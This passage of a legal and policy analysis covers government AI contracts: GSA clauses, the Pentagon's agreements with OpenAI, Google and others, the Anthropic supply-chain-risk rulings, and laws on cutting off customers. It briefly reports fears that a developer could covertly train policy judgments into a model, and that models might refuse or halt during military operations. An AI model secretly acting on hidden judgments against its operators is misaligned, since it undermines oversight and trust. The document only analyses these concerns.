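Under the redraft, the government would also have to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The redraft gave suppliers no matching right to suspend service to an agency after notice. The general ban on suspension is in the commercial terms, which GSA reissued a month later.

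The clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its contracting rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists no change since June to the any-lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals. The final clause still overrides conflicting usage policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A developer that wants to keep a restriction would be wise to have it written into the order's scope of work.

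The June draft let the government suspend use of a model until the supplier had fixed performance problems. The final clause broadens this power, letting the government suspend use "at any time". If the government terminates for cause, the supplier may have to pay the costs of removing the system, but GSA capped these at 25% of the affected order's value.

### What the Pentagon's suppliers have agreed to

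Most of the Pentagon's AI agreements are secret. The public knows about them from company statements, press reports and a few released records, some of which The Intercept sued to obtain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described a close relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A companion article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), reported that the military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

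OpenAI says its signed $200 million contract does not include the phrase "minimal refusal rates", according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). The phrase is therefore better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of the terms it secured. The request fits the January memorandum, since a model that rarely refuses leaves the developer with less influence over how the military uses it.

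OpenAI has disclosed the most about its terms. It reached an agreement on classified use on 27 February 2026 and announced it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. The published contract language permits use for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The published text tied the limits on surveillance and weapons largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI announced additional language in early March prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

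OpenAI also kept a good deal of technical control, by its own account. It said that its models would run only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones, that it would run its own safety filters, and that staff with security clearances would stay involved. If that is accurate, OpenAI could notice and block some forbidden requests without ending the contract, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

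OpenAI's filters could still conflict with its contract. If they blocked a request the Pentagon considered lawful, the department could argue that OpenAI was withholding a use it had agreed to allow. OpenAI says it has full discretion over the filters, but the published passages do not show which side would win.

OpenAI also said that, as with any contract, it could terminate the agreement if the government violated it. But an ordinary federal contractor has to keep performing during a dispute. OpenAI may have better terms. Its original $200 million award, from June 2025, was an "other transaction" agreement, which the Pentagon uses for prototypes. The standard procurement rules, including the *Disputes* clause, generally don't apply to these agreements, so the parties can negotiate their own way to resolve disputes. If the classified agreement has the same form, it could contain a right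 to terminate for breach. OpenAI has not published a termination clause, so the only evidence for this right is the company's own statement.

Google's agreement is known only from press reports. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had agreed to classified use of its models for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported text, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google had no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it had to help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asked. If the report is accurate, Google has much less control than OpenAI claims to have. The report did not establish whether Google could terminate the agreement after a breach.

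Even less is public about the other suppliers. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted an all-lawful-use standard for classified systems. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, AWS and Nvidia to put AI on classified networks. The announcement referred to lawful operational use but did not specify who could suspend service or on what grounds. With so many suppliers, one company would struggle to stop a military use by withdrawing alone.

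### Limits set by Congress

Under an any-lawful-use clause, Congress can immediately narrow what the Pentagon may do with a model by outlawing a particular use, without changing any contract. But if Congress repealed a legal restriction that a developer relied on, the developer would lose that protection unless its contract preserved the old rule. OpenAI says its agreement does this for the surveillance and weapons rules it cites.

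Congress has so far focused more on which AI suppliers the Pentagon uses than on when those suppliers may stop service. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and to set security requirements for AI suppliers. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI to kill without human authorisation, conduct domestic mass surveillance or launch nuclear weapons. If passed, the act would give a developer firmer grounds for a complaint, but the developer would still need a way to find out about a violation.

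### A British comparison

Britain's Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract in September 2025 for a sovereign cloud on an isolated network. The contract's suspension terms are not public, but a British buyer would probably expect something like the Core Terms that Britain's central purchasing body has used for many government contracts. Those terms let the supplier terminate if the government leaves a large undisputed bill unpaid after a reminder, but give the supplier no comparable right if the government breaks a usage policy.

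If the ministry's contract is similar, Google could stop service more easily over an unpaid invoice than over misuse. Even a contract that gave Google stronger rights to stop service over misuse would be hard to enforce on an isolated network.

### Comparison of contract terms

The rows on Project Nimbus and Google's Pentagon agreement rely on leaked or reported terms, and the row on OpenAI relies on the company's own statement.

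| Arrangement | Supplier's right to suspend | Host | Supplier's view of use | Remedy for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial cloud terms | Broad, sometimes without warning | Provider | Account data and some automated monitoring | Suspend at once, terminate later |
| Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry | Yes, under standard terms | Microsoft | Business records, not the ministry's files | Microsoft disabled selected services |
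| Project Nimbus | None, even after a breach | Google and Amazon, mainly in Israel | Amazon says it has none | Unknown, with penalties for a supplier that stops |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | None unless negotiated | Depends on the order | Human review only where strictly necessary, and logged | File a claim and keep performing |
| GSA redraft, June 2026 | None unless negotiated, but a narrower licence | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | File a claim and keep performing |
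| OpenAI and the Pentagon | OpenAI says it can terminate for breach | Cloud only | OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff | Block requests or terminate |
| Google and the Pentagon | Not public, but no veto over lawful operations | Classified systems | Not public | Not public |

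## What did the courts decide in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon?

Two federal courts reached opposite results on the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The Washington ruling is bad for any developer that wants to restrict how a government uses its model, because it lets the Pentagon treat an openly stated contractual limit as a security risk.

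### The negotiation and the February deadline

In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment of Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained by email that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law.

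Amodei exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. A company that hoped to use the military's dependence on it as leverage would have had little reason to make that offer.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said that if Anthropic didn't accept all lawful uses by 5 pm on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Or he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude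 was a danger and the other that it was essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

The government was calling Claude a threat to national security, but it also forbade Anthropic to withdraw the model immediately. Hegseth said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the handover.

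### The case against Anthropic

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2010 provision that protects the Pentagon's national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to file two cases, both on 9 March, because only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 act. Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that it did not receive the determination until 19 March, so it sued before seeing the reasons.

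Those reasons came from a four-page memorandum that Michael completed on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude if an operation crossed the company's red lines, and complained that it wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions.

He later explained that the approval role referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who, in a conversation with a military software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

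The better argument is about the phone call, because a commander who has to ask a company for permission has reason to worry even if the company can't interfere with the software. But the commander would only have had to call about uses that the contract forbade, and the Pentagon could have avoided the problem by choosing another supplier for those uses.

Anthropic answered that it could not access a model after delivering it, and Michael's account changed. In a declaration on 17 March, he still warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were saying that the Pentagon feared Anthropic would secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a future model, and that access to deployed models was not its "true concern".

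That fear is harder to refute, because a developer shapes how its next model behaves and testers can miss a tendency that appears only in rare situations. But the same is true of every AI company. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model, so its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic without a trial because she found no real dispute over the facts that mattered. Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She held that the company's public arguments about weapons and surveillance were protected even though they arose from a contract negotiation.

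She found direct evidence of the motive in the government's statements. When Hegseth announced the designation, he attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government answered that it would have done the same to a company that refused its terms without saying so publicly. Lin didn't believe this. Anthropic had worked with similar limits for two years, and the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance during that time. Nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

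The government's lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon, so signing the contract would not have removed the danger. This doesn't fit the possible explanation that Michael thought a company would lose its reason for sabotage once it gave up its limits.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. It had labeled an American company a security threat and excluded it from federal work without first showing it the evidence or letting it reply. Officials may skip these steps in a real emergency, but Lin saw no emergency, because the Pentagon itself decides when to install a new model. She thought a reply could have made a difference, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access.

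The third problem was the statute, Section 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them by email, and she held that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by "stubbornly" insisting on contract terms. She added that the Pentagon had skipped two of the law's safeguards. It had not explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.

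The judge also found the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors unlawful. The government admitted it had no statutory basis for that order. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon remained free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from somebody else.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for a military to choose another vendor, which Lin allowed, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounting.

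### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The designation under the 2018 act stayed in force throughout. In April three judges of the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it while they considered the case. They weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

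At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges seemed unimpressed by Anthropic's point about remote access. Judge Gregory Katsas said it didn't matter whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third, Judge Karen Henderson, saw no sign of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

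The judges divided the same way in the final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

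Much depended on how the court read the verbs "manipulate" and "deny". The act covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to "deny" or disrupt its operation, among other effects. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile conduct. The majority instead applied the verbs' ordinary meanings. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". These passages appear in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court.

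On this reading, it hardly mattered that Anthropic had no off switch, because a developer also controls a model by deciding before delivery what it will refuse to do. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He seems to have meant a model that stops because of its built-in limits, without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

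The Pentagon's own tests should catch a model that regularly refuses military work. They are less likely to catch one that would refuse only in an unusual battlefield situation, and the majority left it to Hegseth to decide how much of that risk to accept.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It concluded that Anthropic was designated because it refused contract terms, not because of its speech, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. The 2018 act normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond. Hegseth had skipped both by citing an urgent national security interest, and the majority treated any error in doing so as harmless, according to Anthropic's later petition.

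Henderson devoted her dissent to the definition. Using the same rules of interpretation and the act's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition, but she argued the opposite, and the Clearinghouse probably left out a "not".

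### How the two statutes define a supply chain risk

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" |
| Effect on the system or product | Deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" its use | Deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" its use |
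| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The statutes' different wording explains part of the disagreement. A supplier that negotiates openly is hard to describe as an adversary trying to subvert a system (§ 3252), and much easier to describe as a person who controls how a product works (§ 4713). A court could therefore consistently accept both Lin's reading of § 3252 and the majority's reading of § 4713.

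But the courts also disagreed about matters that don't depend on either statute. They considered much the same events under the same Constitution, and only Lin found retaliation. Her case also covered Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and such broad measures look more like punishment than removing one product from military systems does.

The majority had some support in the text of § 4713. Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one item on the list, and it left out the word "adversary", which appears in the older law. But courts often interpret a general word in light of the specific ones beside it, and "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat.

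The majority's definition is also weak because every software licence restricts use in some way. A licence for 500 users, for example, does not allow a 501st. If motive is irrelevant, the definition does little to separate dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones, and the decision about which to exclude depends almost entirely on the defense secretary's judgment.

### Contractual limits as a security risk

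Henderson wrote that, under the majority's definition, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

Anthropic barely fits that description because it has no technical control over Claude Gov. A developer that could stop misuse more effectively would fit it better, so a hostile secretary could designate it more easily. For example, a developer might negotiate the right to suspend the Pentagon's access after a serious breach, and run the model on its own servers so that it can use that right. Its contract would then state that it may "decline to grant or allow" the use of its product.

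OpenAI says the Pentagon accepted the company's safety filters and its right to terminate, so the Pentagon evidently doesn't currently regard such terms as an unacceptable risk. But the ruling gives OpenAI little assurance that a later secretary would agree.

The secretary still has to find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security, so the decision does not make every usage policy a supply chain risk. The majority upheld one such finding, about software for military systems. A court might demand better reasons if an agency excluded its payroll software supplier over a late-payment clause.

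Even so, a designation threatens a company with large losses. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told Lin that the measures against it, if they all took effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. More than a hundred business customers asked about the consequences of dealing with Anthropic, and one partner moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a rival's model. Anthropic's estimate included the effect of Hegseth's order to contractors, which Lin has since struck down, so the remaining designation should cost it less.

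After the September ruling, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome suggested that government contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that stops using them may choose its next model partly by how few restrictions the developer imposes.

Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests contractors may become more careful about publicising their disputes with the Pentagon. But keeping quiet might not protect them. If the majority is right that Anthropic's contract terms led to the designation, the company would have faced the same penalty even if it had refused quietly.

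### Questions the rulings leave open

Neither court decided whether a vendor may suspend service or terminate a contract because the government has broken it. Anthropic never accused the Pentagon of using Claude for surveillance of Americans or autonomous killing, and it never tried to stop service. The usual duty of federal contractors to keep performing during a dispute was not at issue either.

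The rulings also do not settle what would happen if the Pentagon signed a contract containing such limits and then ignored them. Anthropic was defending limits that the Pentagon wanted to remove from future agreements. A developer would have a stronger complaint if the Pentagon had recently accepted its limits, but the majority's definition contains no exception for restrictions the government has agreed to.

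Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court considered whether he could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms. Neither court said that a developer must offer its model for all lawful uses, or that the Pentagon must buy a model with restrictions. Either side could still have stopped doing business with the other, and Amodei had offered to make that easier, but the government also chose to designate the company.

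### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also argues that an American company received less procedural protection than foreign groups get before the government lists them as terrorist organisations. Anthropic also raises the missing notice and, citing Lin's findings, the evidence of retaliation.

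The court had not announced a decision on the petition by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and appeals courts reject most such petitions. But the 2 to 1 vote and the conflict with Lin's ruling make this petition stronger than most.

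In April the government also appealed the California case to the Ninth Circuit, asking it to overturn the temporary injunction that Lin had issued on 26 March. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit eventually agrees with Lin about retaliation and the D.C. Circuit keeps its present view, the Supreme Court would have a reason to step in.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its sales to military contractors for their other work.

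## When does the law permit, require or forbid a cutoff?

A provider must obey the law even if it has promised never to suspend a customer, and a court is very unlikely to order it to commit a crime to keep that promise. A sanctions order can override such a contract overnight. But neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law requiring providers to cut off customers who misuse a model, and some laws penalize providers for stopping service. For most misuse, whether a provider can cut off access therefore depends on the contract.

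### Sanctions and export controls

US sanctions forbid American companies to serve people and organisations on the Treasury's lists without a licence. Sanctions depend mostly on who the customer is, so a sanctioned bank loses its account even if it only uses a model to draft invoices. A police force that uses a model to hunt dissidents can keep its account unless a government has listed it. Export controls restrict who may receive certain goods, software and technology. They can also restrict how these are used, but those rules mainly cover military uses such as building missiles. The Commerce Department can impose export controls on a single company by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

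A provider that cuts off a customer because of sanctions has a strong defence in its home courts but a weak one in the courts of the customer's country. In 2020 Google closed the account of Tsargrad, a Russian television channel, citing US sanctions on its owner. A Moscow court ordered Google to restore the account and imposed a daily penalty that doubled every week. Tsargrad then tried to collect the money in other countries. Google asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to block these efforts and obtained a temporary order, which was later replaced by one that both sides agreed to. The High Court of England and Wales also granted Google injunctions in *Google LLC v Nao Tsargrad Media* (2025).

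By then Google's Russian subsidiary was bankrupt. A foreign judgment hurts a provider most in countries where the provider has property to seize. Google and Amazon have data centres in Israel, so Israel could collect damages over Project Nimbus much more easily than Tsargrad could collect its penalties in London.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act resembles the EU's safety laws for products such as machinery and toys. It distinguishes a provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system. Under Article 3, withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply. Recalling it means getting back, taking out of service or disabling the copies that deployers already have.

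The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring.

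| Article | Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the Act's rules | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts |
| 79 | A national authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system that breaks the rules, within 15 working days at most | 2 August 2026 |
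| 92 | The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

Article 20 deals more with defective systems than with customers who misuse them. Suppose an employer buys a general writing assistant and uses it to rank job applicants, which the developer never intended. Hiring is a high-risk use, so under Article 25 the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system and take over most of the duties. The developer would have to cooperate with the employer, but Article 20 would not require it to close the employer's account.

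Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. A customer that used a model for one of them would break the law. It is less clear whether the developer would too, but in its 2025 guidelines the Commission expects developers to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse of this kind and to prohibit it in their contracts. A developer that knew about the scoring and did nothing would have a weak defence. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would probably not have applied to Unit 8200's archive of phone calls.

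The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models are broader. Under *Article 93*, it can request measures against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model without such a concern, as long as the request is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission's AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers.

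To evaluate a model, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or to the source code, according to the summary of the European Commission's *Article 92*. Draft procedural rules would also let it inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. These powers suit a model that is dangerous for everyone, but they are too broad a response to one customer's misuse.

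A recall of a copy on a customer's own server works only if someone other than the developer cooperates. National authorities can help, because Article 79 lets them give orders to any "operator", which includes importers, distributors and deployers. For example, the French authority could order a hospital in Lyon to stop running a faulty diagnostic system on its own server, but it would have no such power over a copy in Brazil.

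The Commission can send Article 93 requests only to the model's provider, and Article 3 defines recall for AI systems but not for models, so it is uncertain how much a provider must do about copies it cannot reach. The provider could stop distributing the weights, end licences and tell known users to delete their copies. The Commission could fine a provider for refusing to take these steps, but would struggle to justify a fine for failing to retrieve a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

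### Human rights standards

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, endorsed by the UN Human Rights Council in 2011, support a cutoff but do not require one, and they are not legally binding. Under the commentary on Principle 19, a company whose customer or supplier harms people should use any leverage it has, meaning its ability to change the other party's wrongful practices. A company without leverage should try to gain it, for example by offering incentives or joining with other companies. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whether leaving would itself harm human rights. The more severe the abuse, the less time the company should allow for change before deciding whether to stay.

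A cloud company's most obvious leverage is the threat of suspension, which it gives up when it signs a non-termination clause. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, criticised Google in *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* for taking on Nimbus although it could not fully monitor or prevent harmful uses. But leaving Nimbus completely would also disrupt Israel's central bank and airports. Principle 19 therefore gives more support to a narrow cutoff, such as Microsoft's, than to abandoning the customer.

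Leverage matters little if the supplier approves of the disputed use. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, compares three technology companies, including Palantir. Palantir describes its Gotham software as "an AI-powered kill chain" and agreed to a strategic partnership with Israel in January 2024. Such a company is unlikely to suspend a military's access for using its software to choose targets.

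The EU has made some of these ideas binding in its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, but cut the directive back before it took effect. The original required a company to suspend a harmful business relationship as a last resort, and to terminate it if the harm was severe. The amended version keeps suspension but drops the duty to terminate. The Council adopted the changes on 24 February 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), and they became Directive 2026/470. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026) describes them as a way to simplify companies' obligations and boost competitiveness. The amended directive will apply from July 2029 to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, with a separate turnover test for foreign companies.

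Even then, the directive will rarely require a cloud company to cut off a customer. It covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". That chain includes suppliers, but on the customer's side it extends only to businesses that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. The directive could require a cloud company to stop buying servers from a factory that uses forced labour, but it doesn't cover what a customer does with those servers. Campaigners could argue that storing a customer's surveillance archive is part of the cloud company's own operations, but no court has yet had to decide this.

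### The Defense Production Act

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 can make it a crime for a developer to cut off access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers the Act gives the president. The president can give government orders priority over a company's other work, which agencies do regularly, including for software. The president can also make a company accept new contracts, and can allocate its materials, services and facilities on conditions the president considers necessary. Governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

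If the Pentagon places a priority order for a hosted model, the developer may later suspend access because a unit is misusing the model. If the suspension counts as a wilful failure to perform the order, it carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the prison term could deter executives. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest with a formal order and immediately ask a court to block it.

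When Hegseth threatened to use the act in February 2026, lawyers disagreed about whether it could force Anthropic to drop its usage limits. The government could argue that Claude without the limits is the same product on different contract terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set those terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the product, so the government was demanding something Anthropic doesn't sell to anyone. Under the act's regulations, a company can normally reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

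Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favoured the government. Anthropic had also removed most of its restrictions for the Pentagon during their negotiations, which makes it harder to argue that its limits are an inseparable part of the product. Even so, the courts have been reluctant to find vast powers in ambiguous laws, and they recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that basis.

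Making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in refusals would be harder to justify. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the First Amendment may protect training as expression. In a similar dispute, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help the government unlock an iPhone, although the government relied on a weaker statute in that case. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) called the threat against Anthropic probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in US history, but they described it as a demand to redesign the model's safety features. Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon more likely wanted only the contractual limits removed, a much smaller demand.

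The act's future is uncertain. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December. The bill became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A House bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the act to 2031. A House committee approved that bill 41 to 0 in April, but by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

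The House bill would allow priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A president could not issue one merely to win a contract dispute. But presidents keep dozens of national emergencies in force at once, and a determined administration might find one it could use to justify an order.

### Court orders to keep serving

European law can also forbid a cutoff, even when a foreign government requires it. The EU's blocking regulation bars European companies from complying with certain US sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the German phone company Telekom Deutschland terminated its contracts with Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held that a company need not give reasons for such a termination, but if the evidence suggests it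 was complying with the listed US sanctions, it must prove otherwise. A court can annul the termination unless keeping the customer would harm the company disproportionately. A German subsidiary of an American AI developer could face the same conflict, with US penalties for serving a customer and European penalties for cutting it off.

In an ordinary contract dispute, the usual remedy is damages. American and English courts order a provider to keep serving a customer mainly when money would not adequately compensate the customer, a test that Parler failed in 2021. A cap on damages can make such an order more likely. In *AB v CD* (2014), the English Court of Appeal stopped the owner of an online marketplace from ending a licence while arbitrators considered the dispute. The contract limited what the customer could recover, so the court doubted that damages would be enough. A court may therefore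 order a developer to restore service even if the developer was relying on a cap to limit what it would owe for a cutoff.

A customer that has plainly used the service for a crime would be much less likely to get such an order, because judges can refuse one to a party that has acted wrongfully in the same matter. German courts more readily order a party to perform a contract, but they too won't enforce an unlawful promise.

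### Is a non-termination clause enforceable?

A non-termination clause probably still binds the developer after an ordinary breach of the usage policy. Companies can generally give up contractual rights, and a developer's usage rule, such as a ban on automated debt collection, is not a law. The clause may be unenforceable if keeping the promise would be illegal.

Courts in most countries refuse to enforce a promise to commit a crime. They may also refuse on grounds of public policy, when enforcement would seriously damage a public interest even if no statute forbids the act. If Harrow, the imaginary debt collector, had a contract that banned suspension, the developer could still refuse to forge court letters. But illegality usually makes only the affected part of a contract unenforceable, so the developer might have to keep summarising Harrow's genuine correspondence.

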